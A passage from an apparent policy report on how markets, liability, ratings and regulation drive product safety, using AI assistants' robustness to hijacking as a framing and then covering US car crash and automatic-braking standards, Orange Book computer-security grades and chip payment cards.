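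Many people could switch assistants. About 43% of Zou's respondents already used different ones for different tasks, so they could move some work elsewhere with little effort. Others would lose saved preferences and past conversations.

### The market for lemons

Buyers who cannot recognise a robust product may not be offered one, even if they would gladly pay for it. The economist George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), mainly through the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer doesn't.

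Suppose an AI email assistant is worth $105 a year to a customer if nobody hijacks it, and a hijacking costs the customer $500. Attackers hijack 1% of robust assistants each year and 11% of fragile ones, so the expected losses are $5 and $55 a year. The robust assistant is therefore worth $100 to a customer and the fragile one $50. Supplying them costs $80 and $40 a year. If buyers could tell the two apart, the robust assistant would be the better business, because it leaves $20 for buyer and seller to share and the fragile one leaves $10.

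Now suppose half the assistants on sale are robust and buyers cannot tell which. A buyer will pay no more than the average value, $75. That is less than the $80 it costs to supply a robust assistant, so firms stop selling robust ones. Buyers realise that only fragile assistants remain and will pay no more than $50. If a share s of assistants is robust, buyers will pay up to 50 + 50s dollars, which covers the robust sellers' costs only when s is at least 60%.

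AI firms can change the quality of what they sell, which gives them a further temptation that Akerlof's car sellers lacked. Even if every assistant were robust and sold for $100, a firm could quietly drop its protections, save $40 per customer and still charge the same price. The market would drift towards fragile products from any starting point.

Real buyers know more than this. They read the news, talk to other customers and can cancel a subscription, and a large company can run its own attacks before it signs a contract. Zou's finding that knowledge is associated with protective action fits Akerlof's account. The robo-advisor experiment fits it less well, because participants learned which adviser came with a proof but did not invest significantly more. Some buyers may not know what to do with the information, and some may not value robustness much.

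### When someone else bears the loss

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses. Better-informed buyers would not solve this problem. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and lost less.

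The same thing can happen with the email assistant. Suppose a hijacked assistant sends fraudulent messages to the customer's contacts, who bear $400 of the $500 loss. A perfectly informed customer now values the robust assistant at $104 and the fragile one at $94. That $10 difference is less than the robust assistant's $40 extra cost, so firms will supply the fragile one, even though spending the $40 would prevent $50 of expected harm per customer.

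### What could break the pattern

Ratings and certificates could help where the buyer bears the loss. In the first version of the example, a certified robust assistant could sell for $100, earning its maker $20 per customer before the cost of certification, while an uncertified fragile one earns $10. Certification is therefore worthwhile for a robust firm if it costs less than $10 per customer. A fragile assistant with a certificate would earn $60 before the cost of getting one, so certification keeps fragile products out only if it would cost their makers more than $50 per customer. A test with a fixed list of known attacks doesn't meet that condition because it is too easy to pass.

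Buyers also have to believe the label. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study that found labels increased trust in AI and another that found no such effect. Crash-test ratings for cars suggest that people don't need to understand a test to use its results.

A warranty avoids the need for a test. If a firm promises to repay any loss from a hijacking, its assistant is worth $105 to a customer whether or not it is robust. The firm expects to pay out $5 per customer if the assistant is robust and $55 if it is fragile, which leaves it a profit of $20 or $10 respectively. It now earns more from the robust version, and the customer needn't know which version it sells. But a customer who loses money must prove that an attack on the assistant caused the loss, which is difficult. A warranty also doesn't cover the customer's contacts, whom only a liability rule would protect because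 they have no contract with the firm.

Visible failures may persuade people more than certificates do. At the end of the robo-advisor experiment, participants learned that their investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This changed their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. But people may never find out that their assistant has forwarded a private file to a stranger. Public failures, like those behind the outcry over pictures edited by xAI's chatbot Grok, are easier to act on, though people can't tell from them whether rival products are any better.

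### Opinion that works through legislators

People can use a fragile chatbot and sincerely tell pollsters they want stricter rules. One customer who leaves gives up a useful tool without changing the product, whereas a law changes it for everybody. A real wish for robust products may therefore show up in legislation even when market demand is weak. Carroll and colleagues interpret their largest group this way, as people who leave ethics to regulators.

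Some evidence suggests that these views would hold up in a political debate. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 US adults in the summer of 2025. Many were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but in the end majorities of both parties favoured five proposals then before Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in contested areas favour a government-designed safety test for AI models, and predicts growing pressure on lawmakers.

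Even if the public presses for a policy, lawmakers may not respond. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy. Changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time, and once they accounted for the views of wealthy people and organised interest groups, the average citizen's preference had almost no influence of its own. However, Paul Burstein's 2003 review of earlier research, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, found that opinion usually does influence policy, and more so on issues the public considers important.

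Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Pollsters have asked about safety in general, so a legislature could satisfy most of the public's demand by requiring companies to publish test results, without setting a minimum level of robustness for products.

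## Cars: crash standards, ratings and automatic braking in the dark

Governments count road deaths, so cars offer better data than any AI product on how outside pressure affects product safety. Almost all new American cars can now brake automatically when a machine learning model recognises a vehicle ahead, and most can also do so for a pedestrian. For several years, many of these systems worked well by day but badly at night.

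### From "safety doesn't sell" to federal standards

In 1956 Ford built its advertising around safety. Its new cars came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to keep the driver's chest off the column, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Carmakers repeated that slogan for decades, although the evidence was poor, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in the 1955 model year, before the campaign.

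In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued that engineers knew how to make crashes less deadly but that their employers preferred to spend the money on styling. The first chapter blamed the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair for a series of accidents. General Motors, which made the car, hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year. In 1972 a study for the government concluded that the Corvair handled no worse than similar cars, so the book's most famous accusation was probably wrong, though its larger argument about crash protection did not depend on the Corvair.

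The act let the federal government set standards for all new cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a safety need and be objective, meaning that any competent tester would get the same result. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the standards, buys and tests a sample and can order a recall. Many of the first standards began as conditions in government contracts. In 1964 Congress had told the government's purchasing office to write safety specifications for the cars it bought, and the new regulators drew on these for the rules that applied to all new cars from 1968.

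### The thirty-year argument over airbags

Seat belts protect only people who wear them, and in the 1970s most Americans didn't. In 1969 regulators first proposed "passive" protection, an airbag or a belt that closes automatically, which works without any action by the occupant. Successive administrations delayed, suspended and revived the idea. They also tried requiring cars that would not start until the people in front had buckled up, but drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement in 1974. A 1977 rule set a timetable for passive protection that would have covered all new cars by the 1984 model year.

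NHTSA withdrew that rule in October 1981, under the Reagan administration. It reasoned that carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach, so nobody could be sure the rule would save lives. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the withdrawal was arbitrary, because NHTSA had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

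The court could only send the decision back, not order airbags into cars. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule that phased in passive protection from the 1987 model year. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat-belt laws, but not enough states did so. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags, and many did. Around 1990 Chrysler made driver airbags standard across its American-built cars. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all cars built from September 1997 and in light trucks built from September 1998.

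Early airbags also killed people. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, mostly in cars built before 1998. Many of those killed were children or short adults sitting close to the bag. The compliance test at the time used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash. Carmakers built airbags to stop that dummy, which takes a large bag that inflates very fast. In 2000 NHTSA added dummies representing small women and children.

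### Ratings

A crash standard sets a minimum, but it doesn't show buyers which cars exceed it. In the late 1970s NHTSA began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the standard required, and publishing measurements of the forces on the dummies. Few buyers could interpret these measurements, and NHTSA switched to a scale of one to five stars for 1994 models. Congress later required the stars on the window sticker of every new car.

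The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, started its own crash tests in 1995. Insurers pay for many of the losses in a crash, so they have a reason to fund information that ordinary buyers could not produce. IIHS chose crashes that the government did not test, beginning with one in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. In a review of its ratings, IIHS (2025) reported that drivers of cars rated good in that test are 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. This figure concerns survival once a crash has happened, so any tendency of safer drivers to buy better-rated cars can't easily explain it.

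Carmakers responded strongly to these tests. IIHS (2023) reports that most vehicles did poorly in its side-impact test when it began in 2003, and that by 2021 almost every vehicle built for the American market earned a good rating. Carmakers also faced other pressures, including a 2007 federal rule that toughened the government's own side-impact standard. The effect of the IIHS roof-strength test is even harder to isolate, because the government adopted a similar standard in 2009, the same year the test began.

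Manufacturers also improved what the test measured and sometimes little else. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. IIHS then found that some had not made the same changes on the passenger's side, and in 2017 it added a test for that side.

### How many lives, and did drivers cancel the gains?

The best-known estimate of what all this achieved comes from the NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, 1960 to 2012* (2015). Kahane first estimated from crash records how much each technology reduces the chance of death. If that reduction is e, and D people died in cars that had the technology, then the number it saved is:

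lives saved = D × e / (1 − e)

Seat belts cut the risk of death for front-seat occupants of a car by about 45%, so for every 100 people who die wearing belts, belts saved about 82 others. To avoid counting the same person twice, Kahane started from the actual deaths and removed the safety technologies from the calculation one at a time. By this estimate, the technologies saved 613,501 lives, more than half of them through seat belts. A later NHTSA estimate for 1968 to 2019 exceeds 860,000.

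Kahane's total includes people saved by equipment that carmakers installed before any rule required it, so it is larger than the number saved by the law alone. It is also based mainly on the chance of dying in a given crash. If safer cars made people drive faster and crash more often, most of the calculation would not reflect that.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers had offset the gains from regulation almost completely. He reasoned that drivers accept some risk to arrive sooner, so they will drive more aggressively when cars make crashes less deadly. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers, and projected it forward to 1972. Actual deaths were about as high as the model predicted without regulation. Occupants were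 less likely to die in each accident, but there were more accidents, and more of the dead were pedestrians.

Critics first challenged Peltzman's model. Leon Robertson pointed out that its data included vehicles, such as motorcycles, that the standards did not cover. In 1981 he compared regulated and unregulated cars directly and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978, with no rise in pedestrian deaths. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that modest changes to Peltzman's equation raised its estimate from no lives saved to thousands a year. Robert Crandall and Graham found some offsetting behavior the same year, but its effect was much smaller than the safety gain.

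Alma Cohen and Liran Einav ran a cleaner test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), because American states adopted belt laws at different times. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly, but belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA's estimate implied. Peltzman's claim that riskier driving completely offsets the gains from safety rules therefore looks wrong, though the official totals of lives saved may still be too high.

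### How a car decides to brake

NHTSA's 2023 proposal *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* describes automatic emergency braking as a set of sensors and subsystems that detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver has not. Most versions use a camera, often with radar. A model trained on labelled road scenes picks out cars and people in each camera frame, and other software tracks their distance and how fast the car is closing on them. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before impact. The system usually warns the driver first and brakes if the driver does too little.

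A car travelling at speed v must decelerate at v²/2d to stop within distance d, so at a given deceleration the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. On a dry road with hard braking (about nine-tenths of the force of gravity), a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 mph, 16 metres from 37 mph and 44 metres from 62 mph. The system has to recognise the obstacle before that point, and it has to be fairly sure, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking magazine article, reports that truckers have complained of false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass. The braking threshold therefore has to balance misses against false alarms, much like the threshold in a misuse filter.

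Darkness is a distribution shift for the camera, and it also removes information that retraining cannot restore. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, partly separated these two effects by analysing 5,894 IIHS track runs with 212 vehicles. The average system could brake in time for a dummy at closing speeds up to 67 km/h (42 mph) by day, 49 km/h (30 mph) at night with low beams, and 67 km/h at night with high beams. With enough light, the same model did nearly as well at night as by day, so a carmaker could improve the product considerably by changing the headlights.

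Radar does not need light, but it did not solve the problem of avoiding pedestrians in the dark. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that IIHS repeated its daytime test in full darkness with eight small SUVs. The one car that used radar alone did as well as it had by day, but it had been the worst by day. Two cars that used only cameras did as well as three that combined camera and radar.

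### A pledge with a low bar

In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers, which sold nearly all the cars in the United States, to promise automatic braking on at least 95% of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that all 20 had kept the promise.

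The carmakers' pledge required an automatic braking system only to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached a stopped vehicle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph therefore passed. The pledge did not mention pedestrians or darkness. Carmakers could also leave automatic braking out of some of their heaviest models, because the 95% target applied to all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds together.

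IIHS estimates that even basic systems cut police-reported front-to-rear crashes by 50%. It is uncertain how much of that reduction was due to the pledge, because nearly every carmaker signed and there is no group of non-signers to compare. IIHS estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make the feature standard three years sooner than a regulation could, but IIHS had helped to broker the deal and was guessing how long a rule would take. That guess now looks cautious, because Congress ordered a rule in 2021 and it has yet to take effect.

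### The night test

IIHS began rating automatic braking for pedestrians in 2019, testing only in daylight, and soon required a high score for its Top Safety Pick awards, which carmakers use in their advertising. At that point, 3 in 5 of the vehicles it tested offered the feature and 1 in 5 earned the highest rating, superior. Two years later, nearly 9 in 10 offered it and nearly half earned superior.

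In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied whether automatic emergency braking prevented real pedestrian crashes. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* used models on which the system was optional, so otherwise identical cars existed with and without it. One method compared crashes per insured car per year, adjusting for drivers' age and other characteristics. The other compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash the system can't influence. For example, if equipped cars have 73 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of the unrelated type and unequipped cars have 100, equipped cars have 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than expected, regardless of who drives them or how far.

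The reduction was indeed 27%, across nearly 1,500 crashes. That figure already accounts for some of Peltzman's concern, because any driver who became careless in an equipped car and hit a pedestrian would count against the system. In the roughly 650 crashes with detailed records, the odds of hitting a pedestrian fell by 32% in daylight and by 33% on lit roads after dark. The study found no benefit on unlit roads at night or at speed limits of 50 mph or more. Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could have missed a small benefit there. But three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night, and the best-selling safety feature of the day appeared not to help in some of the most dangerous conditions.

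IIHS responded with a night test, announced in August 2022 in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. The track must be no brighter than it would be under a full moon (below 1 lux). In one scenario, an adult dummy crosses in front of a car traveling at 12 or 25 mph. In the other, the dummy represents someone walking along the edge of the lane, and the car travels at 25 or 37 mph. Testers run each trial five times with high beams and five times with low beams. Of the first 23 vehicles tested, 19 had earned a superior or advanced rating in the daytime test, but only 11 did at night, and four earned no credit.

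From 2023 the top award, Top Safety Pick+, required at least an advanced night rating. The number of models winning either award fell from 101 to 48, though stricter rules on side crashes and headlights also contributed.

### What happened on retest

The Honda Pilot is the clearest before-and-after example. The 2022 model earned no credit in the night or daytime test, and the redesigned 2023 model earned superior ratings in both, according to IIHS's *Improved passenger-side protection boosts Honda Pilot to Top Safety Pick+* (2023). The night ratings can't have prompted the redesign, because Honda must have settled most of it before the first ones came out. The daytime test, which Honda had known about for years, and the ordinary arrival of newer cameras and software are more likely influences.

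Three of the eight vehicles that IIHS rated basic at night in 2022, the Ford Explorer and two versions of the Volkswagen Atlas, won 2026 IIHS awards (IIHS, 2026). To win, they needed at least an acceptable rating in a pedestrian test that now combines day and night. The other five may have improved too, since a car can miss the award for unrelated reasons, such as weak protection in the back seat.

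AAA, the American motorists' association, found the same trend in its own trials. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (AAA, 2025) reports that cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions, up from none in 2019. AAA tested the same four models as in 2019, which ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* lists as the Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Four cars are too few to describe the market. But AAA's trials had no bearing on IIHS awards, so it is less likely that carmakers had merely tuned their systems to the IIHS tests.

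Some automatic braking systems respond poorly to reflective clothing, a weakness that none of the ratings had covered. *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (Smith, 2025) describes tests in which IIHS drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards dummies in various outfits. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit most of them. Both slowed for dummies in black clothing but drove straight into dummies wearing the reflective stripes that help human drivers see road workers. The CR-V had won the top IIHS award for 2023, which required at least an advanced night rating.

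The German motoring club ADAC found something similar in six newer cars, according to Fakti.bg's *ADAC*. Every car stopped for an adult dummy in a simple warning vest, but nearly all failed to stop when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear. ADAC thinks the sensors are adequate but the software misclassifies what they detect, so manufacturers could fix many of these cars with an update. Neither the law nor Europe's main rating programme requires them to.

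Nobody has yet shown that cars with better night ratings hit fewer people at night. IIHS acknowledges that the value of a good pedestrian rating over a poor one "has yet to be established". Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that American pedestrian deaths fell in the first half of 2025 by more than in any year since records of this kind began 15 years ago. The drop is consistent with better braking, but deaths also depend on traffic, speed and street lighting, and most cars on the road are older than the night test.

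### The federal rule

In March 2022 IIHS itself asked for a law in *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark*, which noted that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. Congress had already told the government to set minimum standards for automatic braking, and in May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for people.

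The tests use lower speeds than those headline figures. The car must avoid a stopped vehicle without help from the driver at up to 50 mph. From 50 to 62 mph, the tester also presses the brake, though too weakly, and the system has to supply the rest of the braking. The pedestrian tests go up to about 40 mph. Night tests allow no more than 0.2 lux of surrounding light, a fifth of the IIHS limit, and the car has to pass on both low and high beams. To check for false alarms, testers drive the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and it must not brake hard. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year and prevent at least 24,000 injuries.

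| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrians in the dark | If a car falls short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 pledge | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or by 5 mph in two | Nothing | The carmaker breaks a promise |
| IIHS top award, 2026 | Acceptable or good score in tests at 31 to 43 mph | Good score in a combined day and night test | No award |
| Standard 127 | No contact at up to 62 mph | No contact, on low and high beams | No sale |

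The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, and several manufacturers immediately asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA's reply in the *Federal Register*, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian scenario and rejected the other requests. In January 2025 the Alliance petitioned a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the group considers stopping without contact from 62 mph unrealistic. The Trump administration took office three days after the filing and froze pending rules for review, and the court has kept the case on hold since February 2025.

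On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers more time to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The proposal, announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is open for comment for 60 days after publication, so the extension is not yet final. Large carmakers would have until September 2031 instead of September 2029, and small ones until 2032. In NHTSA's early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. According to the notice, as quoted by Land Line, manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars and so could not legally sell them. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on false braking, so the performance requirements may change too.

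Cathy Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She argued that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that the industry had been given more than five years. The first point is weak, because a system that meets the 2016 pledge may still be unable to stop a car in time from 62 mph. The second is stronger, because carmakers knew in 2024 what the rule required, and extending a deadline when firms fall behind gives them less reason to hurry next time.

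The government had also planned to add pedestrian braking to its own ratings programme for 2026 models, but NHTSA (2025) postponed this by a year. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that an industry group had complained that NHTSA had not published the pedestrian crash test procedures. The complaint was reasonable, because carmakers need the procedures to design for the test.

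### Which instrument moved the engineers

The pledge did most to spread automatic braking, and ratings probably did most to improve it. The best evidence for ratings comes from vehicles that IIHS had not rated for crash avoidance. In October 2026 it published its first such ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, which are listed in Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War*. Only two of the 11 earned acceptable or better in the test with other vehicles, while IIHS reports that more than 77% of 2026 passenger models tested so far did. Several of the poor performers came from Ford and General Motors, which sell better systems in other models. Part of the gap must have other causes, because heavy vehicles are harder to stop and their makers redesign them less often. Some of these pickups also exceed the pledge's weight limit. A gap this wide would still be surprising if ratings had done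 nothing.

The evidence from timing is weaker. IIHS replaced its old vehicle-to-vehicle test, which every car was passing, with a harder one at 31 to 43 mph that adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer. Three of the first 10 models did well in April 2024 and 22 of the next 30 by February 2025, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The first group contained only small SUVs and the second included many luxury cars, so the shares aren't comparable. More than 70% of all 2025 models tested earned acceptable or good, a year before the top award required it. Carmakers may have been preparing for the award, or the technology may have been improving anyway.

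No car has to meet Standard 127 yet. It may already influence the design of vehicles that will go on sale in 2029, though the proposed delay may weaken that influence. NHTSA's administrator justified the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", while IIHS praises its rapid progress. NHTSA and IIHS are measuring different things. A rating gives partial credit to a car that slows from 37 mph to 10 before it hits someone, but the rule fails that car. Carmakers can also aim for top ratings with some models and ignore others, whereas the rule applies to every model, including the cheap and unfashionable ones whose buyers never look up a score.

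## Computer security: graded systems for government buyers and chip payment cards

Computer systems and payment cards, unlike car brakes, face deliberate attackers. Two American programmes tried to make them harder to attack. From 1983 the Defense Department published grades for commercial operating systems and expected government buyers to require good grades. From 2015 the card networks made shops and banks pay for counterfeit fraud if they had not adopted chips.

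### Secrets on a shared machine

In the 1960s the US armed forces protected classified data by locking the computer in a vault. This stopped working once many people could use one machine at the same time from remote terminals. By 1970 the Air Force wanted to run classified airlift missions on mainframes that people without security clearance also used, and an expert panel warned that no existing system could do this safely. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts what followed. Lipner worked on the Air Force's early projects and later managed a team that tried to build a top-graded system.

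The hardest attack to stop was the Trojan horse, a useful program that secretly does something else. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a text editor that an enemy agent has tampered with. The editor can open any secret file the officer can, and copy it into an unclassified file that anyone can read. Researchers proposed two rules to prevent this. A program may not read anything above its user's clearance, and a program that has read secret material may not write to anything classified lower. The second rule blocks the copy whatever the editor does, so nobody has to inspect every program for tampering. The security kernel, a core part of the operating system, would check every access against these rules, and it had to be small enough for experts to analyse completely. Like a certified defence, this design was meant to give a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has thought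 of yet.

### The grades

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, appeared in August 1983. Schaefer was chief scientist of the evaluation centre that the Defense Department had set up inside the National Security Agency. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he recalls that the Orange Book's writers first tied each grade to a real or planned system.

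| Grade | What it added | Example in the 1982 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Nothing; for products that failed | None |
| C1 | Users log in and choose who may open their files | Unix |
| C2 | A log that ties security events to individual users | RACF, an add-on for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Classification labels, with the two rules enforced on part of the system | An older system with labels added |
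| B2 | The rules enforced throughout, and a search for hidden leaks | Multics, a system designed with security in mind |
| B3 | A core that contains only security code | A redesign of Multics that the Air Force had cancelled |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | SCOMP, a small Honeywell system |

For A1, the developers had to write the security policy as a mathematical model and describe the system's design in a formal language. They then used theorem-proving software to show that the design never broke the model's rules. They did not have to prove that the program matched the design. By one estimate from the time, a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day. At four lines a day, SCOMP's kernel of about 10,000 lines would have taken one person ten years. A planned higher grade, A2, would have included the code, but it was dropped as beyond the state of the art.

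The proof also covered only the leaks included in the model. A program that has read a secret file can send it out one bit at a time by keeping the processor busy or idle at agreed moments, and an unclassified program can read the bits from the timing. Designers could slow such leaks but not remove them all. A machine-learning certificate is limited in the same way, because it covers only input changes within its radius.

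Government evaluators graded products for free and published a list, so a purchasing officer could ask for "B2 or better". Manufacturers were expected to earn a C2 quickly, treat B1 as practice, and then build products for the higher grades as demand grew.

### How the plan failed

Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Of these, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above, and several of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

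Slow evaluation was one reason. The people who wrote the criteria thought they had been precise, but soon found that they disagreed about what their own terms meant. Evaluators settled each dispute with a formal ruling, which Schaefer says could take weeks, months or years, and the rulings tended to add requirements. Even products used as examples for the classes fell short. IBM's RACF, the model for C2, earned only a C1. Lipner recalls that it lacked a safeguard against leftover data from deleted files, while Schaefer recalls that customers could switch off its log. In both accounts, IBM was protecting the product's speed.

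By 1990 the centre was finishing about five evaluations a year, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 National Academies report on computer security. Newer technology had often replaced a product by the time it was rated. The Air Force adopted a secure database that the software company Sybase had taken five years to develop, and would be using it for a year before evaluators reported anything on it.

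Many government buyers also did not insist on graded systems. The National Academies committee looked at 30 government tenders from 1989. Only 13 called for the official security standards, three of those left out the grade, and five of the 30 had no security requirements. An Air Force purchasing office dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because nobody sold one that complied. Schaefer describes another case, in which a purchasing officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2 because only Multics met it, so the requirement would shut out competitors. The requirements were meant to create a market for secure systems, but these officials would not apply them until competing products were already on sale. Schaefer could not even persuade most of the centre's own managers to use the systems on its list.

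Some buyers demanded A1 for offices where everyone already had clearance and B1 would have been enough, and one asked for A2, a grade that did not exist.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, came closest to selling an A1 system that ordinary customers might have wanted. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems share one computer as if each had its own. Customers could keep their old programs and run Digital's existing operating systems at different classification levels, while the kernel kept the levels apart.

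*A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991), by Paul Karger, Mary Ellen Zurko and colleagues, is the developers' account of building the kernel. To stop anyone from planting a back door, they kept the development machine off the company's network, in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 program statements, compared with about 1,000 instructions in an Air Force demonstration kernel from the 1970s. The team did not finish the formal specification, but they believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating and reported a very successful trial with outside users.

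Digital cancelled the product in 1990, nine years after the project began. By the full outside trial in late 1989, the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models. The product did not support Ethernet, the usual way to connect office computers. Customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations, and export controls made sales abroad difficult. Lipner, who ran the group and made the decision, judged that the market would never repay the cost of fixing these problems.

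Lipner therefore has an interest in blaming weak demand, but other companies had the same experience. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over a B3 rating, and the company gave up formal proofs. Slow development and evaluation made secure systems expensive and outdated, so buyers chose other products, and low sales kept prices high.

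Commercial customers didn't fill the gap. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records than about stopping a cleared user's program from leaking them, and they had no classification levels to enforce. The rules also irritated users. On ADEPT-50, an earlier system used in the Pentagon during the Vietnam War, any file a user created took on the highest classification of everything that user had opened in the session. Schaefer recalls that people regularly made files that their colleagues, and sometimes they themselves, could not open.

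### What the lower grades achieved

In 1987 the government set a lower requirement, ordering agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992. This policy, known as "C2 by '92", worked much better. Most big manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated, and Lipner notes that agencies soon had trouble buying one without a C2 rating. Completed evaluations rose from 4 in 1991 to a peak of 17 in 1994. A C2 rating required only features that many systems already had or could easily add, and a manufacturer could sell the same version to everyone.

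Log-ins, file permissions and audit logs are now ordinary, though Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and their findings showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. By 2014 the American body that had succeeded the evaluation centre had concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

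These findings are mainly about the lower grades, which certified security features and paperwork more than resistance to attack. Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating in 1996 that applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled. Schaefer still maintains that the structure required from B2 upwards blocks large classes of attack. That may be right, but so few people used such systems that there is little evidence either way.

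### How the stripe was copied and what the chip changed

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the card number, the expiry date and a short check code, which never change. Any device that reads the stripe can therefore copy everything needed to make another card. Criminals collected this data by fitting hidden readers to cash machines and petrol pumps or by breaking into shops' computers, then wrote it onto blank cards that shop terminals could not distinguish from the originals. In late 2013 thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target.

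A chip contains a secret key that the bank also knows and that never leaves the card. For each purchase, the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number. The chip combines these with a counter of its past transactions and uses the key to compute a code:

code = MAC(key; amount, date, random number, counter)

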